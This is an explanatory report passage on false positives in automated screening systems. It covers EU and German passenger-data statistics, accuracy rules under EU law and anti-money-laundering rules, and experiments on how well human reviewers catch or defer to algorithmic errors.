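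Test data usually contain a far higher proportion of real cases than live data, because testers need enough of them to measure sensitivity. If half the cases in a test are smugglers, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% will have a precision of 99.4%, but at the border, where smugglers are much rarer, its precision is 1.8%. A buyer should therefore recalculate precision from the test's sensitivity and false positive rate and the live base rate. This works only if the innocent people in the test resemble those at the border.

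### What the law requires

The AI Act's accuracy rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant measures in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs.

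Article 15 does not name the measures, and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) lists appropriate accuracy among the Act's open questions and finds a central difficulty in its breadth, since the same words must cover very different technologies and uses. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank on regulation.)

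The declaration goes to the organisation that uses the system, not to the people it flags. It also can't establish what share of flags will be correct (the precision), because that depends on whom each customer screens. A border agency that relied on the declared figure without measuring its own flags could comply with the instructions without knowing its precision.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish transparency reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) objected that the term "accuracy" was too vague. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure when forbidden posts are rare, and the Act specified neither a test dataset nor how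 to decide which posts break the rules.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addressed part of this objection. Platforms have had to use its templates for data from July 2025 onwards. They must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated them. Where possible, they should describe how the error varies between groups. But each platform still chooses its own test data and standard for what counts as a correct decision, so figures from different platforms may not be comparable.

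The template's request for recall "for automatically removed content" is also oddly worded. Recall can't be calculated from removed posts alone, because it also depends on the forbidden posts that the software missed, so a platform has to sample the posts it left up. Elsewhere the template requires a measure of users' exposure to forbidden content, such as its share of all views, and a platform that samples views for this will have some evidence about misses. Information on the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

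Bank supervisors concentrate on how banks choose and test their thresholds. New York's rule on payment monitoring, as published by Justia, calls for thresholds designed to detect possible laundering, tests before and after a system goes live, documents that explain the assumptions, and continuing analysis of whether the thresholds still make sense. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016) notes that the regulator softened its draft after industry comments, so these features are mandatory only where they apply to a programme "reasonably designed" to detect suspicious activity. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has similar guidance and advises a review at least once a year.

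In the EU, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) issued draft guidelines in June 2026. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms would have to test their monitoring regularly and carry out a documented validation whenever they materially changed its logic. They could let software close alerts only if the automated analysis found no sign of suspicious activity or other serious risk. According to Abbott Pugh's *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026), AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. It had considered requiring firms to use specific registers to check their customers, but chose general principles instead.

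### Is there a legal limit on false positives?

None of these rules sets a numerical ceiling on false positives, and neither do the PNR Directive or the judgments on it, though a specialised law or technical standard may set one for a particular system. Performance requirements do include numbers. Edakoth and colleagues report that government uses of face recognition typically require a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, with fewer than 5% of true matches missed. These requirements describe what agencies need from the technology and give a wrongly matched person no rights.

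A legislature that wanted to limit errors would first have to choose between limiting the false positive rate and limiting the share of flags that are wrong. At the low threshold, the border agency would easily meet a 1% limit on the false positive rate, although 98% of its flags are wrong. If the law instead allowed at most 90% of flags to be wrong, the agency would have to use the high threshold and let half the smugglers through. The 90% limit would be easy to meet for a common offence and perhaps impossible for terrorism.

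Without a ceiling, a bank risks more by raising too few flags than too many. U.S. Bank paid a penalty for suppressing flags, whereas a wrong flag mostly harms the customer. A cautious compliance officer therefore has good reason to keep the threshold low and leave reviewers to handle the extra flags.

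## How many flags turn out to be wrong in practice?

In air passenger screening, reviewers rejected about 81% of the flags they checked across the EU in 2019 and about 59% in Germany in 2025. These overturn rates would equal the share of wrong flags only if reviewers always decided correctly, and the authorities seldom find out whether they did.

### EU figures for 2018 and 2019

The best-known statistics come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a background paper to its review of the PNR Directive. For each year, it gives the share of passengers the software flagged and the share whose flags human reviewers upheld.

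| | Flagged by the software | Passed on after review | Share of flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In 2019, the software flagged 59 of every 10,000 passengers, and the passenger information units passed 11 of those on to the police or another authority. They dropped the other 48, or 81% of those flagged.

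In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU relies on this paper to state that at least five out of six flags were incorrect in 2018 and 2019. Five out of six is 83.3%, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even if the true figures for 2019 were 0.595% and 0.105%, the values most favourable to the court, units would have dropped only 82.4% of flags. The 2018 percentages are smaller, so rounding affects them more, and the true share for that year could be anywhere from about 82% to 86%. The figures for both years support "at least four out of five".

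The court's description of the dropped flags matters more than this small difference. The court wrote that they "prove to be incorrect" on review, and EDRi later wrote that the people concerned were "falsely identified". The Commission's wording was more cautious. For 2019 it gave the share of passengers whose data the Passenger Information Units had sent to the authorities, and for 2018 the share of hits that a review had confirmed.

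A reviewer may drop a flag because the software has found the wrong person, such as a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database (the Commission's example), or because the reviewer can't tell whether the match is right. In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB (2021) pointed out that booking data often lack a date of birth, so comparing them with police databases will almost inevitably produce some "false or at least unverifiable matches". Suppose the police want a Thomas Becker born in 1974, and a passenger named Thomas Becker books a flight without giving a date of birth. If nothing else in the booking helps, the reviewer has to drop the flag, even though the passenger may be the wanted man.

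Reviewers can also drop a flag on the right person for legal reasons, for instance if the alert has no link with air travel. According to the German federal government's answer to questions in parliament, *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, Germany has applied the court's requirement of such a link since February 2023 and has trained its reviewers to meet the stricter standard. A country that follows the judgment more closely may therefore drop more flags, even if its software makes no more mistakes.

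The Commission presented the small percentages of passengers as evidence that the screening was well targeted. The EDPB replied by converting the percentages into numbers of people. It took the 1.1 billion passengers who flew in the EU in 2018, removed the 16% on domestic flights and applied the 2019 rates to the remaining 924 million. On that basis, the software would flag about 5.45 million people a year. Reviewers would clear 4.44 million of them and pass on 1.02 million.

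This calculation gives an idea of the scale but is probably too high for those years, because the EDPB assumed that airlines sent data on nearly all these passengers. In Germany, only 20 airlines were connected to the system by spring 2019, half of them for testing, compared with 423 in June 2026.

The Commission also warned that the national statistics were "not fully standardised" and that countries differed in how much data they collected. The share of passengers flagged more than doubled from 2018 to 2019, but this may only mean that more countries had started screening or were using more databases. These figures are old and come from the first two years of the system. *Passenger name record (PNR)*, the European Commission's public page, refers to the same 2020 review for evidence of results.

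### Germany in 2025

Germany's figures are more recent and more detailed, because members of the Left Party regularly ask for them in parliament. The latest are in the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The German passenger information unit belongs to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA).

In 2025 the unit received data on 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. Its software compared them with police databases and with "patterns", the German term for pre-determined criteria. The unit groups a passenger's hits on the same flight into a single case. The databases produced 242,427 cases and the patterns produced 4,615, and staff reviewed all 247,042.

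| | Number | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases raised by the software | 247,042 | 100% |
| Cases passed on after review | 100,406 | 40.6% |
| Measures against wanted people | 12,819 | 5.2% |
| Arrests (included in the measures) | 1,556 | 0.6% |

The reviewers dropped 146,636 cases (59.4%), or about one for every 1,200 passengers. If these were all false positives, the software wrongly flagged about 0.08% of passengers, far below the 0.5% assumed for the imaginary border agency. Most of its flags still failed review because wanted people are rare among air passengers.

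Much less is known about the hits that the unit forwarded after review. It forwarded 76,204 because of alerts on objects, such as travel documents, and the government has not evaluated what came of them. Such a match can be correct even if the passenger has done nothing wrong. For example, someone who reports a passport lost, then finds it and flies with it, could set off an alert.

The outcomes are clearer for alerts on people. The police and customs took 12,819 measures: 5,408 targeted open checks, 2,848 inquiries into where someone lives or is staying, 2,549 covert checks or observations, 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry. The government counts a measure only if officers met the passenger and established that this was the person in the alert, so these figures are good evidence that the software and the reviewer identified the right person. They don't show that the person had committed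 a crime, since the police also issue alerts for witnesses and possible victims.

The success rate for cases concerning people is uncertain because the unit can pass on up to five hits in one case, and the government does not specify whether the 76,204 object alerts are hits or cases. If they are cases, the remaining 24,202 of the 100,406 cases concerned people, and the 12,819 measures represent a success rate of 53%. If they are hits, more than 24,202 cases concerned people and the success rate was lower.

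Where no measure followed, the passenger may have been the wrong person, but there are other explanations. The Left Party's members of parliament note that airlines also send data on people who book a flight and never take it. According to their summary, the unit passed on 87,845 confirmed hits in 2022, and officers met only 19,827 of the passengers on arrival. That gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show how many of the hits were wrong.

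### The missing figures on patterns

The harder problem of mistaken inference arises in the cases from patterns, which made up only 1.9% of German cases in 2025. The government does not report how many of them were confirmed on review.

The overall overturn rate doesn't show how well the patterns worked, because it is compatible with reviewers having dropped any share of the pattern cases, from none to all. They would have dropped 60.5% of the database cases if they dropped no pattern cases, and 58.6% if they dropped all of them. The list of measures doesn't help either, because it covers only people who were already the subject of an alert.

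The unit had 83 active patterns in October 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). The Federal Police had requested 53 of them, customs 27 and the BKA three. In May 2024 there had been 56. The number of cases the patterns produced fell from 6,831 in 2024 to 4,615 in 2025. Officials may have written narrower patterns, which would fit the duty to reduce false positives, but a narrower pattern can also miss more smugglers. The unit reviews its patterns at least every six months, so it presumably knows how many of each pattern's hits its own staff reject. Publishing those numbers would reveal more about the software than the overall total does.

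### Comparing one year with another

The German figures for 2024 and 2025 are largely comparable. Those for 2023 look similar but use a different unit.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Raised by the software | 383,778 hits | 214,240 cases | 247,042 cases |
| Cases passed on | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share dropped | unclear | 58.0% | 59.4% |
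| Passed on because of object alerts | 53,773 | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Measures against wanted people | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

In both 2024 and 2025, the software raised about 1.4 cases per 1,000 passengers, and reviewers dropped nearly the same share. Measures rose by 23%, faster than passenger numbers, but arrests rose by only 2%. Most of the increase in measures came from targeted open checks, which rose from 3,908 to 5,408. The unit passed on up to three hits per case in 2024 and up to five in 2025, which may have inflated the figure for object alerts, if that figure counts hits.

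In 2023, reviewers dropped between 46% and 82% of the 383,778 hits. The exact share is unclear because they passed on 68,856 cases, each of which could contain up to three confirmed hits, the maximum the unit then forwarded. If every case contained one, reviewers dropped 82% of hits. If every case contained three, they passed on about 206,600 hits and dropped 46%. The 2024 rate of 58% falls within this range, so the software may not have improved between the two years.

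The system seems to have improved since its first months. The Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019) confirms that manual review upheld only 277 of the first 94,098 hits, or about one in 340. The unit was not yet using patterns, so these were all matches with police databases. When asked whether the matching software was at fault, the government blamed the data, because most airlines did not collect birth dates or other details that would help to identify a passenger reliably. It did not consider different spellings or scripts to be the main problem.

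A change in the counting unit cannot explain the whole difference between 0.3% in those months and about 41% in 2025. Better data may have helped, and so may the large number of object alerts, because a passport number identifies a document much more precisely than a name identifies a person. The government has not published enough detail to separate these effects.

Germany also flagged a far smaller share of passengers in 2025 (0.14%) than the EU average in 2019 (0.59%). Germany counts cases while the Commission counted passengers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The countries in the Commission's average may have used broader databases or looser matching rules, and their individual rates could have varied widely.

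Some published comparisons use the wrong denominator. *BKA*, a report by the German news site heise online, compares the 1,525 arrests in 2024 with 548 million data records and describes the success rate as very low. Airlines sent an average of about 3.6 records per passenger that year, so the arrest rate per passenger was about 3.6 times the rate per record. The Left Party made a similar mistake with the 2022 figures by dividing the 19,827 people whom officers met by 424.3 million records and calling the result a share of all passengers.

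Even with the right denominator, the 2024 rate of one arrest per 100,000 passengers does not measure the software's accuracy, because a perfect system would also produce few arrests if few wanted people fly. The rate is more relevant to whether the screening justifies collecting everyone's data.

The official figures may also contain mistakes. The government reported 616 arrests on flights within the EU for both 2023 and 2024, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

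### How much time the reviewers have

The BKA's unit had 100 filled posts when the government answered the questions for 2025. Divided equally, the year's cases come to about 2,470 per post. Assuming 220 eight-hour working days a year, that is about 11 cases a day, or about 43 minutes per case.

The real time per case is shorter, because not everyone in the unit reviews hits. Its staff also handled 7,120 requests to search stored passenger data in 2025, up from 4,805 the year before. If half the posts were for reviewers, each reviewer would have about 22 cases a day and 21 minutes per case. That would still be ample time to compare a name, birth date and passport number with an alert. It would be less ample for a case flagged by a pattern, where the reviewer has to look for an innocent explanation of someone's travel plans.

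A yearly average also understates the workload in busy periods. The unit processed data from about 38,000 flights within the EU in January 2025 and more than 62,000 in August. Cases increased by 15% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of filled posts grew from 93 to 100, so cases per filled post rose by about 7%.

By this estimate, German reviewers have a lighter workload than critics of passenger screening sometimes imagine. The figures don't show how long reviewers spend on a case or how often a second reviewer would reach the same decision.

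### Errors that the records do not reveal

To find out how many of the 146,636 cases were dropped correctly, the BKA would have to recheck a random sample of them with better information, such as the passport details that border officers see on arrival. If 1% of the dropped cases concerned people the police were really looking for, reviewers would have missed about 1,470 of them, almost as many as the police arrested.

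The unit needs to hear from the police what happened in the cases it passed on. Austria's unit generally does not find out. In an answer published by the Austrian Parliament, the government said that the unit does not process the results of investigations, so any successes that follow from its hits are not evident. A unit in this position cannot tell which of its confirmed flags were wrong, and its reviewers get little chance to learn from their mistakes.

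A correct flag may also add nothing. The EDPB examined one of the Commission's success stories, in which police arrested a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences as soon as he landed from outside the EU. Border officers would have checked him against the Schengen Information System anyway, and the EDPB concluded that the booking data had only given the authorities more time. Some of the German arrests may be similar, since 982 of the 1,556 took place on entry to the country. A count of correct flags includes all these people, many of whom the police might have caught without the screening.

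The statistics do not include wanted passengers whom the system fails to flag. The software never receives data on some of them, because airlines without a connection to the German system carry about 9% of passengers and the law does not cover private flights. The software may fail to flag others. National authorities told the Commission that booking data contain spelling mistakes and information in the wrong field, such as an e-mail address where the payment details should be. These errors can produce false matches and hide true ones.

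Travel agencies and tour operators make the problem worse. The Commission found that they make up to half of flight bookings in some countries and often give the airline little more than the passenger's name. They withhold contact and payment details because they fear that airlines will approach their customers directly. Reviewers then have less evidence to clear innocent passengers, and rules about payment methods cannot work because the payment details are missing.

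New EU rules should help units check identities by requiring airlines to send passport data from check-in through a central router, so that units can compare it with bookings. The router was still under development in June 2026. Once it works, software could rule out many people who merely share a name with someone on a list, and the overturn rate should fall even if reviewers work as before. The new data will help much less with flags based on patterns, such as travelling with an unusual amount of luggage, because passport data does not explain a passenger's behaviour.

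### Error rates in other fields

In the German table, 59% of flags were wrong if a flag counts as right when a reviewer confirms it. The share rises to 95% if a flag counts as right only when officers take a measure against a wanted person, and to 99.4% if it counts only when they make an arrest. The two higher figures would overstate the software's error rate, because they treat every object alert as a mistake.

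People in banking often say that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but that figure is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts. Analysts close 850 after a quick look, investigate the other 150 and report 50 to the authorities. The bank could put its share of false alerts at 85% or 95%. If the police followed up only two of the reports, a critic could put it at 99.8%. Readers can't compare one bank with another, or a bank with a border agency, without knowing which stage each figure is based on.

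None of these percentages would show how many of the 1,000 customers were laundering money. An analyst may close an alert because the bank lacks evidence, as with the unverifiable Thomas Becker. A bank that fears a penalty may also report doubtful cases to protect itself, which lowers its share of "false" alerts even though its software and customers are the same.

Live face recognition can have a low false positive rate even when many of its alerts are wrong, so it matters which error rate the police publish. If their cameras scan 100,000 faces and raise 50 alerts, ten of them for the wrong person, the false positive rate is about 0.01%, but 20% of the alerts are wrong. The false positive rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera, while the share of wrong alerts is more useful to an officer deciding how to approach a person the system has just flagged.

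An officer who stops someone after a street alert can often establish their identity within minutes, so wrong alerts should be easier to count there than in a bank. But officers can only check the identity of people they stop. If an officer looks at the two photographs and decides not to act, the alert may still have been right.

For online content, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. The post is usually available for a second check, but a platform's moderator compares it with the platform's rules, while a prosecutor compares it with the law. An insulting post may break the rules and still be legal, in which case the platform counts the flag as correct and the prosecutor counts it as a false positive.

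## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes in experiments?

In experiments, reviewers catch anywhere from less than a third to about 90% of the system's mistakes. They do best when they can check a flag against clear evidence, such as a photograph, and worst when they lack the knowledge or information to check it. They also reject correct flags, and in some experiments their changes made the results worse than the software's own.

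### Spotting false face matches

Edakoth and colleagues tested people on real mistakes by four commercial face-matching programs. They sorted the false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one program, with no time limit. Nine pairs were false matches, three from each band, and the other three showed the same person on different days.

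The table applies the volunteers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people. The rate for the middle band follows from the sensitivity scores in the paper.

| False match rate of the band | False matches | Wrongly accepted | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 21% | 2 |

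The paper wrongly states that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. The share of false matches that volunteers detected fell from 91.5% to 79%, while wrong acceptances more than doubled.

Stricter settings still leave far fewer errors after review. If an agency sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000, its reviewers receive all three bands and miss about 88 false matches. At 1 in 100,000, they receive only the last band and miss about two. At either setting, the software also produces about one even closer false match, a kind the experiment did not include. These numbers are rough because the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, which are probably harder than average.

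The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches, so they would have rejected a third of the correct flags. These pairs were difficult because the researchers picked the true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest band. The programs missed at most 1% of true matches at every threshold in the experiment, so making their threshold stricter would lose far fewer true matches than using an untrained reviewer.

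The results also varied by program. In the strictest band, volunteers wrongly accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the programs and about 29% from the worst one, according to the paper's sensitivity scores. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this when choosing software. But each program supplied only three pairs per band, so one or two exceptional lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

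Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, who did not see the software's result and worked with clear, well-lit photographs. Trained examiners, though, would probably make fewer mistakes. Three-quarters of the pairs did not match, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different" and so made them look better at detecting false matches and worse at recognising true ones.

### Seeing the software's answer

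An officer who reviews a face match normally knows that the software reported a match. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, studied this situation with 94 people from German universities. Each person judged 192 pairs of faces, a quarter of them unaided and the rest with a program's answer shown alongside. The program was right about 93% of the time.

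The program helped a little overall. For a typical participant and pair of faces, the researchers' statistical model implies about 92% correct answers without help and 93% to 94% with it. But among participants who believed that the program was 95% accurate, the model implies about 95% correct answers when the program was right and 73% when it was wrong. Part of this gap is probably due to the faces, since pairs that software gets wrong are often hard for people too.

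*Warning people about the risk of AI error* avoids this problem by comparing people on the same images, which showed light and dark cells that participants had to classify. Unaided participants made mistakes 4% of the time on the images for which a simulated AI gave the wrong answer. Those who saw the AI's answer made mistakes about a third of the time, so most of their errors came from the suggestion.

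Telling reviewers to ignore the software may not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with a fictitious algorithm that labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% wrongly. The labels influenced participants even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person using a face recognition system did worse than the system alone, but a more skilled group did better.

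A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which an AI suggested diagnoses to physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who saw no suggestions made the AI's mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of these errors would probably have occurred without the AI, so an experiment with no unaided group can greatly overstate how much people defer to software.

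### Unfairly harsh marks

Another way to isolate deference is to compare an AI's mistake with the same mistake by a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. In the harsh version, four of the pupil's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was, so the fair mark was 2. A checklist showed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

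The teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points away when it came from an AI, an unadjusted difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22% increase given in the paper's summary.

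For lenient marks, the average distance from the fair mark was 1.9 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 when it was labelled as an AI's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval was wide, ranging from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark with the AI label to 0.41 points further away. The label could therefore have a moderate effect in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

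This asymmetry is worrying for human review because a flag, like a harsh mark, counts against the person it concerns. But the AI label explains only a small part of the error. The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one, and teachers corrected only about half of that difference, whether the mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague. Some may have had their own reasons for weighing the answers differently. Still, the larger problem seems to be that people stay close to a first judgement, whatever its source.

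The effect of the label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Each teacher marked a single exercise in an online survey, and no real pupil's mark depended on it. A tired teacher with 30 exercises and no checklist might defer more or rely more on their own judgement.

### Changing a prediction without new information

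An older experiment tested what people do when they can change a prediction they cannot verify. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose between predictions from a statistical model and from another person, knowing both were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the prediction, and the other could adjust it.

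Letting participants adjust the model's predictions raised the share of choices in its favour from 66% to 73%. It also made the final predictions slightly worse. They were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not change them. Participants adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors but only 60% of the worst ones, which were off by at least 26 points, and their changes to these were also smaller.

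Participants seemed to miss the most serious mistakes because they had little chance of recognising them. They had only the facts that the model had used, and the researchers did not tell them how accurate their answers were. If a pupil with an unpromising profile did extremely well, nothing on the screen would show it. The loss of accuracy was small, about 0.6 percentile points. The experiment is good evidence that people do not improve predictions by adjusting them on instinct, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can look up new information.

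Later work supports this distinction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers worked with an algorithm. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly used context that the algorithm did not have. For example, an adviser who talks to a student may learn about an illness or a family problem that gives them a reason to depart from the prediction. The estimate does not prove that every such intervention was an improvement.

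### Obvious errors and errors that require knowledge

Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others, even within one task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the mistakes. Each worker saw the suggested figure next to the original table and decided whether the figure was correct.

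The workers caught 82% of errors in which a figure was misspelled (for example, with two digits confused) or invented, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to recognise by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% of the workers accepted a figure that looked wrong but was correct under the rules.

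These results fit the distinction between mistaken identity and mistaken inference. Checking a birth date against a sanctions list resembles comparing two numbers in a table, while judging whether a large transfer is innocent more closely resembles applying the emissions rules. People who are good at the first task may therefore be poor at the second.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants rarely followed wrong AI advice when they could see the right answer for themselves, doing so in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The error counts exclude rounds in which nobody could determine the right answer.

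### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how much performance usually varies. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

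Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. A doctor deciding whether to use an AI compares working with it to working unaided, and the pooled results for that comparison are encouraging. An agency that already has screening software needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the software. The pooled results suggest that a reviewer may make decisions less accurate when the software is better at the task than the reviewer.

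The same team's earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

Neither average shows what would happen to a particular flag. The results varied widely, and the 2026 analysis includes creative tasks and excludes the simple predictive models that many agencies use for screening. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding may still be useful to agencies, although the comparison does not prove that dividing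 the work caused the improvement.

### Experiments with professionals

Some evidence suggests that experts doing familiar work resist wrong advice better than students and online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while most of the nine relied on online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. A scoping review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

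Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

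More recent medical experiments give very different figures:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. They changed their minds to agree with the AI in only 67, and this corrected 29 wrong judgements but spoiled 38 right ones.
- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading medical images rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the loss was 9.6 points.
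- In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI greatly improved readers' overall accuracy, but they followed about three-quarters of its false positives.
- In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group consisting mainly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI overall and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice.

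The pathology paper's automation bias rate of about 7% is not comparable with the nurses' 50%. The 7% is the 38 spoiled judgements as a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the 50% is a share of incorrect recommendations only. The pathologists also spoiled more judgements than they corrected when they followed the AI.

In the experiments with medical images, the AI's advice helps more than it harms, on average, as long as the AI is right in more than about a quarter of cases. Medical AI usually meets that threshold. But a reviewer who sees only flags for a rare event may be working with a system that is wrong most of the time. If wrong flags lowered the reviewer's accuracy as much as wrong advice did in these experiments, the reviewer might do better without seeing the system's verdict.

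Professionals may also accept a system's bias, or replace it with their own. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some chose without AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

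The researchers told the group using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but that group still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals' choices favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias, and the discriminatory one turned it into a bias against women. The professionals often ignored both systems, partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred.

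The participants had little incentive to act otherwise, because the researchers paid them according to how well the chosen applicants performed and offered no reward for fairness. Real companies may have similar priorities. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment shows that a professional who has the power to overrule a discriminatory system may not do so, even after a warning.

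### Checking security alarms

Review removed many errors in the experiment reported in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. The experiment compared security inspectors with software on 33,819 X-ray images, and an expert then decided which had been right.

| | Software's flags | Flags that inspectors also rejected as unsafe | Share kept |
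|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | 8,288 | 7,448 | 90% |
| No contraband | 4,952 | 479 | 10% |
| Total | 13,240 | 7,927 | 60% |

If security staff had acted only on flags that the inspectors agreed with, precision would have risen from 63% to 94%. But they would have let through 840 items of contraband that the software had found, and sensitivity would have fallen from 96% to 86%. Inspectors also spotted 339 items that the software had missed, which they could do only because they looked at unflagged images too.

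These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The expert recorded no contraband in the 19,495 images that both the inspectors and the software had cleared. That would be surprising in such a large set, so both may have missed contraband that the figures don't include. About a quarter of the images contained contraband, a far higher proportion than in most real screening. The inspectors would also have judged less independently if they could see the software's result.

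When most alarms are false, professionals may start to dismiss the true ones. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger gave 122 airport security screeners a simulated X-ray task with help from an explosives detection system. In one condition, the system raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags, and 30% of its alarms were right. Screeners in this condition ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong "cry-wolf effect" and recommend clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are right.

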